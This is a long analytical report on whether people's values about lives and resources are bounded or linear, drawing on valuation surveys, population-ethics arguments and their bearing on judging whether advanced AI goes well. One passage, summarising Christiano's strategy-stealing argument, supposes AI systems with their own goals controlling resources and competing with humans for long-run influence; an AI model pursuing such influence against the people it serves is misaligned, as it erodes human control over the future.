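Bounded value predicts steep payments for birds because the survey told respondents that 8.5 million waterfowl used the migration route, far more than the numbers to be saved. Suppose the value of N living birds follows the saturating curve N/(N + k). Saving 200,000 of the 8.5 million is then worth between 100 and 103 times as much as saving 2,000, whatever positive number k is. A logarithmic curve gives about 101 times. Within her budget, someone who thinks the value of birds has a ceiling should therefore raise her offer about as steeply as someone with linear values. A ceiling on the value of birds can't explain why the average offer rose by only a tenth.

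The curve could instead start again with each new programme. A hundred programmes that each save 2,000 birds would then be worth $8,000, while one programme that saves all 200,000 would be worth $88. This may describe how people feel about good deeds, but it sets no limit on the value of the future.

Amiran and Hagen (2010), in *The scope trials*, show that payments can respond arbitrarily little to scope, without any error by respondents, if preferences are "directionally bounded". Roughly, a person has such preferences if there is a limit to how much ordinary spending she would give up, however much of the environmental good she got in return. This limit on what she would sacrifice doesn't imply a limit on how good she thinks the outcome could be. She could refuse to sell her house, however many birds that would save, and still think that saving twice as many is twice as good.

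### Extending the curve by a factor of 10²⁰

Suppose the bird payments do measure value. The table shows three curves that all pass through $80 for 2,000 birds and $88 for 200,000. It extends them by a further factor of 10²⁰, to 2 × 10²⁵ birds, which would weigh more than three Earths at a kilogram each.

| Curve | 20,000 birds | 2 × 10²⁵ birds | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power, with an exponent of 0.02 | $84 | $228 | None |
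| Logarithmic, adding $4 for each tenfold increase | $84 | $168 | None |
| Saturating, with k = 202 | $87 | $88 | $88.09 |

The group that read about 20,000 birds offered $78, less than the group that read about 2,000, so no rising curve fits all three averages. The power curve grows only about 2.6-fold over the extra 20 orders of magnitude, but it has no upper bound and would reach a million dollars if the number of birds increased by a further factor of about 10¹⁹⁶.

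Better data wouldn't solve this problem. We can take any curve that rises forever and make it level off just above the largest number in the experiment. The new curve has a ceiling but fits every answer as well as the original. Experiments at ordinary scales therefore can't identify a bound, however many people take part.

For decisions about space, the steepness of the curve may matter more than whether it has a limit. Someone whose values follow the power curve with an exponent of 0.02 would consider a future with 1% of the resources 91% as good as one with all of them. She would consider the whole reachable universe less than three times as good as one well-used solar system. Although her values are unbounded, she would act much like someone whose values are bounded.

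Other surveys imply much steeper curves. *Economic Preferences or Attitude Expressions?* (Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade, 1999) describes an unpublished study of the risk from chlorinated drinking water. People would pay about four times as much ($15.23 instead of $3.78) when the number of deaths was about 600 times as high, which implies an exponent of about 0.22. With that exponent, losing 99% of the resources leaves only 37% of the value, and the reachable universe is worth about 60,000 times as much as one solar system. A person with these values would prefer a 10% chance of using every reachable star well, with extinction otherwise, to a guaranteed utopia around one star, but a person with the bird exponent would not. It would be reckless to settle that choice by whether people's answers about ponds or tap water are the better guide.

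### Answers constructed on the spot

Kahneman and colleagues doubt that such answers are prices. They think people who name a sum are expressing an attitude, mainly a feeling of liking or disliking, on a dollar scale. Their evidence includes a study in which 1,441 visitors to a San Francisco science museum judged some of 37 public issues. Each visitor used one of four scales: willingness to pay, political support, importance, or the satisfaction expected from contributing. The scales ranked the issues in much the same order, with correlations between 0.76 and 0.87, so dollar answers seem to provide little information beyond what importance ratings provide.

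Someone who pictures a single oil-soaked bird may still notice how many birds there are, but according to Kahneman and colleagues, she adds the number as one more consideration when she should multiply by it. In one experiment, people read about population declines of different sizes in popular and unpopular species, then either rated the importance of each decline or decided how much of $40 to spend on reversing it. A larger decline raised their answers by about the same amount for both kinds of species. If people were multiplying the loss by how much they cared about the species, the larger decline would have raised their answers more for the popular ones.

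The result counts against linear values, but less clearly against diminishing ones. Someone who values the total loss logarithmically would produce the same pattern, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors.

The population experiments provide a test that avoids this problem. Participants preferred 10,000 neutral people to 1,000, although total happiness is zero in both cases. Caviola and colleagues also found that people who preferred larger neutral civilisations tended to prefer larger happy ones, with a correlation of 0.70. About half of the variation in people's preference for larger happy populations is therefore associated with a preference for larger populations regardless of happiness. Some of this association may reflect how people use rating scales.

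Picturing a typical case may also explain why participants preferred a miserable world when extra, slightly less miserable people were added to it. Kahneman and colleagues report that a painful episode seems less bad if it ends with an extra period of milder pain. Both additions increase total suffering but make the typical person or moment less miserable.

Answers can also depend on what people have just been thinking about. Kahneman and colleagues asked 100 museum visitors about damage to coral reefs and about a rise in multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, among the elderly. The reefs scored higher on importance when each problem was judged first (3.78 against 3.24), but myeloma scored higher when each was judged after the other (4.26 against 3.62). The researchers suggest that people first compare reefs with other environmental problems and myeloma with other diseases, and that seeing both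 reminds them that they generally put health first. In a second study that asked for money, myeloma was ahead in both cases, but its lead grew from $24 when the problems were judged first to $50 when they were judged second.

Peter Diamond proposed a test that can in principle separate constructed answers from bounded values. After allowing for income, the payment for a whole should equal the payment for one part plus the payment for the rest once that part is secure. A person with bounded values passes because she offers little for the rest, so the total still adds up. Kahneman and colleagues think people clearly fail. They cite a survey in which people valued protection from oil spills off Alaska at $85 on its own, but at 29 cents when they first valued environmental protection as a whole and then divided up the sum.

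Carson had already objected to this use of such results, because economic theory predicts that people will pay less for a good that comes later in a sequence, after they have bought substitutes and spent some of their money. An almost 300-fold fall is harder to accept, but the theory sets no threshold for when a fall is too large.

People who construct answers can still answer consistently. In the experiment that set higher averages against larger totals, participants who favoured the total in one comparison tended to favour it in the other four. Cronbach's alpha, which measures this consistency and has a maximum of 1, was at least 0.90. This suggests that people differ in how much they care about totals, though someone answering five similar questions in one sitting may simply want to be consistent.

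### Does thinking harder bring people closer to linear values?

If people have linear values and only misjudge the numbers, helping them with the numbers should bring their answers much closer to proportional. The best evidence that this can happen is the study of war deaths, where presenting casualties per day made judgments almost proportional. People also rank medical treatments by lives saved when they see the treatments side by side, and on reflection most of Bartels's students endorsed counting lives.

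Reflection had a modest effect on judgments about population size. When the choice was between 1,000 people at +100 and a billion at +50, reflection moved the average answer about a sixth of the way toward 7, the answer a committed totalist would give.

This effect hardly depended on how many happy people there were. Reflection raised the average by 0.57 points when the larger population had 100,000 people, 0.62 when it had a million and 0.64 when it had a billion. If participants had started adding up happiness, the effect should have been much larger for the billion, whose total happiness was 10,000 times that of the 100,000. For unhappy populations the effect did grow, from 0.07 to 0.33 to 0.42. Reflection may have made people more sensitive to the amount of suffering, but not much more sensitive to the amount of happiness.

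Caviola and colleagues warn against assuming that intuition always favours averages. A happiness level of +90 is easy to judge because the scale ends at 100, but a total of 9,000,000 has nothing obvious to compare it with. They suspect that intuition could favour totals when the total is easier to see. Even if people did shift from averages towards totals, that would not show that their values are linear, because a person can put a ceiling on the value of total happiness.

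Several attempts to make people scale their answers have failed. Coleman and colleagues taught people to multiply probability by harm, but this didn't change their priorities. Asking about a city first didn't change them either, although it halved the threshold for humanity. In *Investigating (sequential) unit asking*, questions about steadily larger groups didn't make people donate more to larger groups. In two studies by Moche and colleagues, asking about one person first reduced people's motivation to help.

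The reminder about the long-term future, by contrast, doubled the share of British participants who found extinction uniquely bad, although it gave no numbers. People seem more ready to consider something they had overlooked than to scale their concern in proportion to a quantity. This fits well with the idea that people construct their answers when asked, but also with the idea that they value humanity's survival and don't much mind how many people there are.

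### The minority behind the average

An average can hide a minority with nearly linear values, but how large a minority depends on the survey question. Suppose one respondent in a thousand valued birds linearly and offered $80 for 2,000 birds. She would offer $8,000 for 200,000, if she could afford it, and that alone would raise the average by about $8, the entire increase in the bird study. If she cared less about birds and offered only 80 cents for 2,000, she would offer $80 for 200,000. One respondent in ten could then be like her without raising the average by more than $8.

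Standard methods can also remove such people from the data. Kahneman and colleagues reduced every offer above $500 to $500 in their study of coral reefs and myeloma. In the Norwegian oil-spill survey, the highest tax anyone could accept was 2,500 kroner. Researchers have good reason to limit extreme answers, since many are careless or insincere, but someone with linear values would also give an extreme answer when the stakes are large.

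A flat average could hide groups of people who want opposite things. Lopes and Kipperberg mention a study in which some respondents wanted more protection for wolves and others wanted less. They also cite a Californian survey on water quality in which a clear response to scope emerged once the statistical model let preferences differ between people. In their own data, accounting for how important each respondent thought it was to avoid environmental damage only changed the elasticity between the smallest and largest spills from 0.27 to 0.25.

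The average response to the choice between 1 billion and 10 billion happy people is misleading because participants disagreed. The mean of 3.71 on a seven-point scale suggests a slight preference for the smaller population, but given the standard deviation of 1.99, at least 17% of participants must have preferred 10 billion and at least 27% must have preferred 1 billion. Similarly, at least 18% of those told to reflect must have preferred a billion people at +50 to 1,000 at +100, although the average leaned the other way.

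We know little about who these people are. Caviola and colleagues report that, in the experiment with the billion people at +50, women gave more weight to averages than men did when relying on intuition, and that the difference disappeared with reflection. But the published figures can't all be right, because the means for women (3.74) and men (4.08) both exceed the overall mean of 3.73 implied by the results for happy and unhappy populations. The next experiment found no significant difference between women and men.

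We also can't assume that these minorities have linear values. In the final population experiment, the 7% to 16% who gave the strongest totalist answer said that 2,000 people would be "much better" than 1,000, or much worse if the people were unhappy. That answer doesn't show whether they would consider two trillion happy people a billion times as good as 2,000. According to Allanson and Robson's model, most of the people it could describe valued populations in proportion to their size, but only over a sixfold range of sizes.

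Most of the 71 people who named existential risk as their most important cause found extinction uniquely bad without any prompting, which makes them the clearest case of a group that differs from the public. Only 14% of them were women, so they may be unusual in other ways too. But people with bounded values can also find extinction uniquely bad, so even this group's answers don't show that their values are linear.

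## Should lay judgments about huge numbers count as moral evidence?

Suppose a well-designed survey found that most people think a galaxy of happy people is hardly better than a planet of them. Governments might have political reasons to follow that opinion even if it were mistaken. But several philosophers argue that it would not be moral evidence that the galaxy really is hardly better, because nobody can judge numbers of that size by intuition.

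### Numbers beyond imagination

In *Intuitions about large number cases*, Pummer (2013) quotes the philosopher John Broome, who warned in 2004 that even the best philosophers have no intuitive grasp of tens of billions of people, because "these numbers are beyond intuition". Broome compared the problem to building bridges, where a builder can judge a log across a stream by eye but needs a theory to bridge a broad river.

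Huemer (2008), in *In Defence of Repugnance*, explains how this limit could distort judgments about population. He retells a joke in which an astronomer says the Sun will burn out in five billion years. A man in the audience panics, then relaxes when he hears the figure again, because he thought she had said five million. Huemer argues that when we imagine a world, our feelings depend on how well its people live and hardly at all on how many there are. Totalists, however, value a huge population of modest lives so highly because of the number of people. Our feelings would therefore favour the smaller, happier world whether or not totalism is true.

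If he is right, flat answers are very weak evidence that value has a ceiling. Suppose 95% of people would give a flat answer if value has a ceiling, and 90% would give one if it doesn't, because so few can grasp the numbers. Someone who thought the two views equally likely should, after hearing one flat answer, be only about 51% confident in the ceiling. Surveying thousands of people would help only if we knew those two percentages, and we don't.

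Huemer adds that people underestimate how small quantities add up. In a 1978 study, people were more willing to wear seat belts when they were told the risk of injury over a lifetime instead of the risk per trip. A sheet of paper a thousandth of an inch thick would be about 18 million miles thick after 50 folds, but most people guess less than a hundred feet. Huemer thinks people make the same mistake when they say that no number of barely good lives could match a million excellent ones.

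In *Against Large Number Scepticism*, Mogensen (2022) replies to Broome and Huemer. He is also unconvinced by the psychological evidence that intuitions about large numbers are unreliable, which includes work on contingent valuation, diminishing sensitivity to additional lives saved, the limits of the brain's number sense, and people's stronger sympathy for single victims. The contingent valuation study about saving birds doesn't isolate a failure of imagination, since respondents may have been guessing the price of the netting that would protect the birds.

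### Can we extrapolate from numbers we can picture?

Pummer grants that we cannot picture very large numbers, but he thinks we can still learn something from smaller ones. He compares two years of excruciating torture for one person with mild hangnail pains that each last a minute and affect a different person. Many people feel that no number of hangnails would be worse than the torture. If they are wrong, it might still take billions of years' worth of hangnails to outweigh it, at about 525,000 hangnails per year.

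Pummer starts with amounts of pain that people can imagine. The torture seems worse than four years of hangnail pain, and worse than 8, 16, 32, 64 or 128 years of it. Pummer argues that if some larger amount would outweigh the torture, our confidence that the torture is worse should begin to fall as the amount rises. He and many others find that it doesn't. He concludes that they would still judge the torture worse if they could picture any number of hangnails, and that this gives them a reason to believe now that no number would outweigh it.

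Huemer's example of folding a sheet of paper shows why confidence that stays steady as a number grows is weak evidence. Going from 4 years to 128 takes five doublings. Each fold doubles the paper's thickness, so after five folds it is about three hundredths of an inch thick, and people are still just as sure that it falls short of the Moon. Yet it would pass the Moon on the 44th fold. Pummer could answer that thicknesses obviously add up, whereas it is disputed whether different people's pains do. The example therefore shows that steady confidence over five doublings can't settle whether enough hangnails would outweigh torture, but it doesn't show that they would.

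Pummer also considers an extrapolation in the opposite direction. Ten thousand hangnail pains, about a week's worth, may seem worse than one second of torture. If 20,000 are worse than two seconds, and so on at the same ratio, then about 630 billion are worse than two years. Pummer replies that many people stop agreeing once the torture lasts minutes or hours, well before the numbers become unimaginable. Huemer makes a similar argument about pleasure. Some philosophers say that no amount of mild pleasure is as good as 50 years of ecstasy, but a thousand years of mild pleasure does seem better than one second of ecstasy. He trusts the second judgment more because both periods are short enough to grasp.

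Linear values also rest on an extrapolation. Most people would agree that a second rescue is worth as much as the first, and a totalist extends this judgment to the ten-quadrillionth happy life. Broome's bridge analogy is a poor guide here, because engineers can learn that a theory is wrong when a bridge falls down, but nothing comparable exposes a mistaken theory of population. If we discard every judgment about scale, we lose the evidence both for and against linear values.

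Huemer tries to avoid this problem by arguing from principles that don't mention large numbers. He compares three worlds.

| World | Population | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 million people at 100 | 100 million |
| A+ | The same million at 101, and 99 million more at 1 | 200 million |
| Z | The same 100 million people, all at 3 | 300 million |

A+ seems better than A because the original million gain and the newcomers have lives worth living. Z seems better than A+ because it has the same people, with higher average welfare and no inequality. If both steps are right and "better than" is transitive, Z is better than A. The same reasoning leads to the Repugnant Conclusion.

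Members of the public may not accept the first step of Huemer's argument. Caviola and colleagues' participants preferred a population of 1,000 people at a happiness level of +100 to the same population with another 1,000 people at +10. In Huemer's case the original people also gain slightly, but someone who cares mainly about the average would still object. A failure to imagine large numbers can't easily explain a judgment about 2,000 people. *The Repugnant Conclusion and intuitions about large number cases*, a student thesis by Jacobsson (2019), similarly suggests that Broome might struggle to defend totalism against versions of the Repugnant Conclusion with smaller numbers.

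Another explanation, from Huemer, is that people ask themselves which world they would rather live in. That is a reasonable worry about the experiments, but it has nothing to do with scale. Judgments about small populations therefore deserve more weight than judgments about trillions. They are evidence about whether averages matter, but not about where value levels off.

### Do philosophers judge better?

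One response is to rely on philosophers who have studied the problem. They know what each view implies, and they have practice in separating the question of which world is better from that of which world they would prefer to live in. They would also rarely misread a welfare scale, unlike some of Caviola and colleagues' participants.

Experimental philosophers, who test thought experiments on ordinary people, have questioned how far anyone should trust intuitions. Stich and Machery discuss an account of this work in which early results suggested that philosophical intuitions might be much less reliable than philosophers had assumed. One argument for this was that intuitions varied strongly with gender, ethnicity and age. If two groups reach opposite verdicts on the same case, at least one of them is wrong, and philosophers have no obvious reason to assume their own group is right. Defenders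 of expert judgment can reply that differences among untrained people show only that untrained people are unreliable, just as beginners' disagreements about chess are little evidence of how well grandmasters judge a position.

The comparison with chess overstates philosophers' expertise, because grandmasters find out whether their moves worked, while no one finds out whether a judgment about a trillion lives was correct. Training can remove misunderstandings without making a trillion easier to picture, and Broome directed his warning at philosophers in particular. The demographic argument is not strong here either, because in Caviola and colleagues' population experiments, a difference between women and men appeared in one study but not in the next.

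Philosophers also disagree. Huemer says that most of them reject the Repugnant Conclusion based on intuition, but Pummer lists seven who distrust intuitions about large numbers, including Huemer and Broome. Where philosophers do agree, they may have influenced one another. Parfit called the conclusion repugnant, so students learn his verdict before they have considered the arguments. People who found Parfit's cases compelling were also presumably more likely to go into population ethics, much as people who find extinction uniquely bad may be more likely to work on preventing it.

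Philosophers' arguments deserve more weight than their intuitive reactions. Anyone can check whether Huemer's two steps lead from A to Z, but his report that he doesn't share the intuition about 50 years of ecstasy should count as one more survey response.

### Is reflection a fair tie-breaker?

If lay people and philosophers both start with unreliable reactions, we might trust what either group believes after careful thought. In the population experiments, people told to reflect moved slightly towards judging populations by their totals. But what people think about while reflecting can determine what they conclude.

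MacAskill's essay *The Saturation View* (Forethought, 2026) illustrates the problem with a sequence of gambles. The first choice is between a guaranteed good outcome and a 99.9% chance of ten times as much welfare, with a 0.1% chance of nothing. The gamble seems better. Accepting a slightly lower chance of ten times as much again also seems better. After 50,000 such steps, the chance of getting anything has fallen to about two in 10²², and the prize is 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ times the original. Someone who considers one step at a time may conclude that value grows in proportion to welfare, while someone who first looks at the final gamble may decide that value must have a limit.

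Pummer and Huemer each recommend a kind of reflection that favours their own conclusion. Pummer asks people to separate the thought that more hangnails are worse from the thought that enough of them would be worse than torture. Huemer asks people to imagine the ecstasy lasting only one second. Both requests are reasonable, but a survey that included just one could push people towards the answer its designer expected.

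Huemer also proposes five questions for deciding when to revise an intuition. Does it conflict with other firm intuitions? Could a known bias explain it? Do several independent arguments count against it? Does it lack support from other intuitions or a theory? Does the opposite view have a natural explanation? He answers yes to all five for the intuition that Z is worse than A. But someone could apply the same questions to the belief that every additional life adds equal value. That belief conflicts with the firm intuition that we shouldn't risk a utopia for a minuscule chance of something larger, and people may hold it only because they formed it in cases involving a few lives.

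A fairer test would give participants the best arguments on both sides in random order, let them revise their answers, and ask them again weeks later. If those who read Huemer first and those who read Pummer first then gave the same answer, it would be worth taking seriously. If the order still affected their answers, reflection would not have settled the question.

### When averages behave like totals

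Even if lay judgments count, they may have surprising implications for real futures. Many participants leaned towards averagism, which seems to make the size of the future unimportant. But Tarsney and Thomas prove that whether size matters under averagism depends on the *background population*, which is everyone who exists whatever we choose. It could include past people, animals and distant aliens.

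Let c be the average welfare of the background population. When that population is large enough, averagism agrees with a *critical-level* theory, which is additive. A life at welfare w contributes w − c, so adding someone makes the world better only if her welfare is above c. Write V(X) for the value of a population X on this theory and |X| for its size. If V(X) is greater than V(Y), averagism also prefers X to Y as long as the size of the background population is greater than

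(|X| × V(Y) − |Y| × V(X)) / (V(X) − V(Y)).

In the example from the beginning of the report, ten billion people have a welfare of 1, and we can either raise them all to 2 or create new people at 1.5. If nobody else exists, averagism always ranks raising the existing people higher. Now suppose that we could create 100 billion new people and that there is a background population with an average welfare of zero. The formula gives a threshold of about 4.3 billion. If the background population is larger than that, averagism ranks creating the new people higher. Tarsney and Thomas note that the Earth has had trillions of vertebrates at any one time in its recent history.

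Much larger numbers are necessary before an averagist would mind losing most of space. If we add n people at welfare w to a background population of size Z with an average of zero, the new average is

w × n/(n + Z).

This is the saturating curve, with k equal to the size of the background population. Suppose humanity could create 10³² lives but creates only 1% of them. If the background population is 10²⁰, the average is practically the same as if humanity had created them all. If it is 10⁴⁰, humanity loses about 99% of the value it could have added. Tarsney and Thomas think the actual background population is plausibly orders of magnitude larger than the population of the region we can ever affect. If they are right, an averagist should care about the size of the future almost as a totalist does, but should measure welfare from c instead of zero.

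That exception is important because a larger future makes the world worse if background lives are better on average than the future ones would be. If most background lives are miserable, adding slightly less miserable ones makes the world better. Tarsney and Thomas prove a similar convergence for the variable-value theories that began with Hurka and Ng, but they cannot give a general formula for how large the background population must be.

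Huemer objects to averagism and variable-value theories because they make the value of having a child depend on the number and happiness of ancient Egyptians. Tarsney and Thomas's result relies on the same dependence. Someone who finds it absurd has a reason to reject averagism, while someone who accepts it can't assume that the size of the future is unimportant. We can't tell from the surveys which of these the public would choose. They mostly described whole worlds or civilisations with nothing in the background, so we don't know how participants who favoured a higher average would rank futures in a universe that already contains trillions of animals.

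### A ceiling that comes from variety

In an April 2026 essay based on work with Tarsney, MacAskill proposes a bounded theory he calls *saturationism*. He compares a world of enormously varied, excellent lives with an equally large world in which everyone is an exact copy of the happiest person in the first. Under both totalism and averagism, the world of copies is better. MacAskill thinks the varied world is better, and that value levels off because near-copies of the same experience add less and less.

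The theory places every possible type of experience on a map, with similar types close together. A good experience adds intensity at its own location and in the small area around it. As a region's intensity rises, its value approaches a limit, for instance by the formula x/(x + 1). The value of the world is the sum over all regions, minus a similar sum for suffering. In MacAskill's simplified version, the map has nine regions, and one type of experience can add intensity to at most six of them. A world containing only copies of one experience is therefore worth less than 6, however many copies there are, while a varied world can approach 9.

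The ceiling also limits which gambles are worth taking. If a guaranteed outcome is worth B and nothing can be worth more than M, no prize justifies giving up that outcome for a gamble that has less than a B/M chance of winning and otherwise yields nothing. In the sequence of 50,000 gambles, stopping makes sense once more welfare would mostly duplicate experiences that are already abundant.

MacAskill suggests a version of saturationism in which value should be almost exactly proportional to welfare until there are huge numbers of near-copies. On that version, saturationism gives no more reason than totalism does to pay as much for 2,000 birds as for 200,000.

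Even under this theory, losing most of space might not be acceptable. As illustrations, Forethought mentions a map with 10²⁴ regions and supposes that a type of experience might need 10³⁶ copies to get halfway to its limit. Getting halfway everywhere would then take about 10⁶⁰ experiences. If humanity settles the stars and creates 10³² century-long lives, with one experience per second, it would produce only about 3 × 10⁴¹. Value would still be rising almost in a straight line, so losing 99% of the resources would lose about 99% of the value. With 10⁵² simulated lives spread evenly over the map, humanity would get close to the ceiling, and losing 99% of the resources would lose about three quarters of the value. These numbers are guesses, but they show that a philosopher can believe in a ceiling and still think it would be terrible to lose most of the reachable universe.

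*The Reified Referent* reports the philosopher Elliott Thornley's objection that no one benefits from the extra variety. MacAskill answered that his claim is about the pattern of value in the world and doesn't imply that each person in the varied world is better off. He considers suffering a more serious problem. If the badness of added suffering also levels off, then once a world contains enough suffering, adding a vast amount more of the same kind could be acceptable for the sake of one barely good life. If it doesn't level off, tiny risks of enormous suffering outweigh everything else.

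Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* argues that a formula tuned to a theorist's intuitions will return the results he wants. MacAskill acknowledges tuning his theory this way. He defends one key assumption, that barely good experiences can add only limited value, partly by appealing to the repugnance of the Repugnant Conclusion. That is an intuition about an enormous population, the kind Broome would tell him to distrust. So the theory can't independently confirm that intuitions about huge numbers are right.

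The preference for variety may be better evidence, since people can consider it without imagining a galaxy. Cosmos Institute says most people would overwhelmingly prefer the varied world, but it cites no survey. Researchers could ask the public to compare ten different excellent lives with ten copies of the best one. On MacAskill's version, the ten copies should be nearly as good as the ten different lives, or better if the best life is much happier than the rest. A strong preference for variety at that scale would therefore suggest that people think the value of extra copies levels off much sooner than his theory implies.

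## Should success with AI be judged by what people actually value?

Lay judgments about huge numbers may be weak evidence of what is good, but they could still matter because people build AI to serve them, and perhaps they should decide what counts as serving them well. A *success criterion* is a standard for judging whether the arrival of advanced AI has gone well for humanity. If AI makes other stars reachable, anyone applying such a criterion must decide how bad it would be for humanity to end up with only a few of them.

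### Keeping humanity's share of influence

One approach postpones the question of what people value. Paul Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019) imagines that humans control 99% of the world's resources and AI systems with their own goals control the other 1%. Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, hopes that humans could then expect to keep about 99% of the influence over the long-run future. He borrows an argument about games in which an extra move never hurts. The second player in such a game can't have a winning strategy, because the first player could make any opening move and then use that strategy. Christiano similarly assumes that humans with equal resources and AI of their own could follow a plan similar to any the AI systems use to gain influence, and gain about as much. He wants this influence to be flexible, so that people can decide later what to do with it.

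His assumption suggests counting AI as a success if humans keep their share of influence. People who disagree about what the future should contain could still accept this criterion, because that influence would leave them the means to pursue their different aims.

But the value of the future is proportional to humanity's share only on a linear view. Suppose humans keep a millionth of 10²² solar systems, which is 10¹⁶. With linear values, this future is a disaster, because it has only a millionth of the value it could have had. With square-root values it has a thousandth, and with logarithmic values about 73%. With saturating values (k = 1) it is a triumph, because it has practically all of that value.

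A person with saturating values might still want humans to have a large share of resources for protection, since a group with a millionth of the resources may be unable to defend them. Forethought suggested in January 2026 that such a group could, because star systems are so far apart and so hard to target from a distance that it might hold one against a much richer attacker. If so, a small share could be safe, and the first division of space could last indefinitely.

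A large share does not guarantee a good future either. A dictator who controlled 99% of all resources would satisfy the criterion just as a democracy would. People might also give their influence away. Christiano accepts that those who care less than average about the long term will have less influence over it. Whether that is a loss depends on whether they ought to have cared more.

### What people want now

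The simplest way to fill this gap is to follow people's present values rather than the values they would hold after long reflection. People will bear the risks of advanced AI, and nobody has obvious authority to overrule them for the sake of a theory most of them reject. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) gives the example of buying your partner a birthday present. You may suspect that endless ethical reflection would convince you that your partner deserves no more of your money than a stranger does, but you would probably still buy the present. On this view, if most people think one happy solar system is plenty, an AI that secures it for them has succeeded.

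The trouble is that people may not have settled values about such things. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, criticise the common practice of treating human values as preferences that a single number can represent. Developers who train AI on human choices often assume that a person picks an option with a probability proportional to

e^(βU),

where U is how much the person values the option and β is how reliably they choose the better one. If β is 0 they choose at random, and as β grows they almost always choose what they value most.

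This formula treats mistakes as random noise, which averages out over many answers. Ignoring the number of birds in a survey is a systematic mistake, so more data would not fix it. An AI that learned from the Atlanta bird survey this way would conclude that people hardly care whether 2,000 or 200,000 birds die. As Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recount, Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed that even a preference for simpler explanations does not always separate what people want from the mistakes they make.

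Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that people construct their preferences from reasons and from values that may not be comparable on a single scale. They propose that AI systems follow standards suited to their social roles, such as that of a good assistant, and that everyone with a stake negotiate those standards. Different systems could then serve different purposes, without any of them maximising the preferences of humanity as a whole.

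That works well for an assistant that drafts letters or plans budgets, but no existing role includes dividing up 10²² solar systems. People would have to negotiate the division, and what they would accept depends on how much they mind losing space. So the shape of their values still matters, but as an influence on what they would agree to rather than as a formula for an AI to maximise.

Even a perfect record of people's preferences would not show whether satisfying them is good. *Lessons from economics* explains that economic theory defines utility as whatever function represents a person's preferences, so people maximise it by definition. This implies nothing about what is good for them. A saturating curve could therefore fit everyone's choices without showing that further happy worlds are worth little.

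### What people would want on reflection

In 2004 Yudkowsky proposed that a powerful AI should act on humanity's *coherent extrapolated volition*. Roughly, this is what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish to be. The AI would act where those wishes agree. The proposal fits with a wish most people already have, which is for others to correct their mistakes. For example, a woman who learns that her survey answer ignored a factor of a million would not want an AI to hold her to it.

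The weak point is the hope that people's improved wishes would agree. Forethought compares moral reflection to a walk. Two people who start from the same place are still close together after ten metres, whichever directions they take, but they may be very far apart after a hundred miles. People now agree that health and wealth are good partly because both are useful for almost any purpose. Once everyone has plenty of both, they will have to decide what to use them for. Even two people who became classical utilitarians would need to agree on which experiences are best and what kind of brain or computer produces them most efficiently.

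Forethought lists the exact mathematical form of diminishing returns among the questions on which people could still disagree after reflection. Suppose half of humanity ended up with saturating values and k = 1, and the other half with k = 10²². Only the second half would have much use for more than a few solar systems, so an AI that acted only on wishes everyone shared would have no instructions about what to do with most of the stars.

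People might also refuse to follow their idealised selves. Politicians pick advisers who share their outlook and ask them how to achieve their aims, but seldom whether those aims are wrong. Forethought suspects that most people would treat reflection on the good in a similar way, or would find their idealised selves alien. Arguments that take millions of years to develop may also be hard to convey in an afternoon, which Forethought compares to explaining online privacy to a Sumerian priest.

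### What is good, whatever people think

A third position is that success depends on how good the future is, whether or not anyone recognises it. The best argument for this view is that some of those affected have no say. Forethought notes that people kill about 200 million chickens a day, and that chickens cannot organise or strike. People who never come to exist cannot complain, and engineers could design digital minds that never do.

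People's values can also change to suit their circumstances. Moorhouse and MacAskill warn that future people might engineer themselves and their children to be content with a mediocre world. If success means giving people what they want, making them want less is as good as giving them more. Someone who judges success by reflective values can object that the original people would have rejected this change, but by then there may be nobody left who rejects it.

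However, people can apply this standard only by using their own judgment. If there are moral facts independent of what anyone thinks, people might learn them and not care. Or, if believing a moral truth always motivates people to act on it, they might avoid learning it to keep their current aims. If there are no such facts, the third position adds little to the second. And a person who is sure that value is linear might feel entitled to risk billions of lives for more stars.

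The positions conflict less if we separate whether a future is good from who had the right to choose it. Voters can have every right to elect a government and still elect a bad one. Someone can therefore think that success depends on what is good and also that no one may impose a good future on people who disagree. On this view, surveys of people's values are mainly evidence about which plans would be legitimate and which compromises people would accept.

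### Dividing space by agreement

People may not need to agree on how value grows with resources if they can divide the resources well. In *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, the engineer Eric Drexler argues that the prospect of enormous growth makes fighting over shares less tempting. He imagines two actors dividing a total that is about to expand, and measures each actor's gain on a logarithmic scale.

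The table shows his example of an actor who starts with half of the total and could end up with either half or 90% of the new total. The last two columns give how much of the greedy gain the actor would get by settling for half.

| Total multiplied by | Logarithmic gain from half | Logarithmic gain from 90% | Half as a share of the greedy gain, logarithmic | The same, linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
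| 1 (no growth) | 0 | 0.59 | 0% | 0% |
| 1.5 | 0.41 | 0.99 | 41% | 29% |
| 1,000 | 6.91 | 7.50 | 92% | 56% |

If a failed grab leaves the actor where it started, these percentages are also the minimum chance of success that would make the grab worthwhile. After thousandfold growth, an actor with logarithmic values should try to take 90% only if it is more than 92% likely to succeed. If failure means a destructive war, the chance of success must be higher still. An actor with linear values needs only a 56% chance, and further growth hardly changes that figure.

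On a logarithmic scale, the gap between having half of the total and having 90% of it is 0.59, however large the total becomes. Drexler argues that this gap looks small beside what both sides can gain. He thinks the logarithmic scale overstates greed, since most people would care more about doubling an income of $100,000 than about receiving $200 million instead of $100 million. But he concedes that the desire for status, and especially for power over others, limits the argument.

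Forethought extends the idea to groups with different moral views. Suppose one group has saturating values with k = 1, another has linear values, and together they have 10²² solar systems. They agree that the first group gets a million and the second gets the rest. The first group then has

1,000,000/1,000,001, or 99.9999%,

of its maximum. The second group gives up one part in 10¹⁶. If they had instead fought for everything with equal odds, each could have expected only about 50% of its maximum.

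The first group would get slightly closer to its maximum by claiming half than by settling for a million systems, so it loses about a millionth of its value by accepting the deal. The second group must therefore offer something worth more than that, such as extra security, since extra stars would be almost useless to the first group. If the second group can raise the chance that the first group's civilisation survives by more than one in a million, both sides gain. Forethought also mentions trading stars closer to home or resources available sooner. In its own, more generous example, the easily satisfied group gets the whole Milky Way. On Moorhouse and MacAskill's count of 20 billion reachable galaxies, the linear group then gives up only one part in 20 billion.

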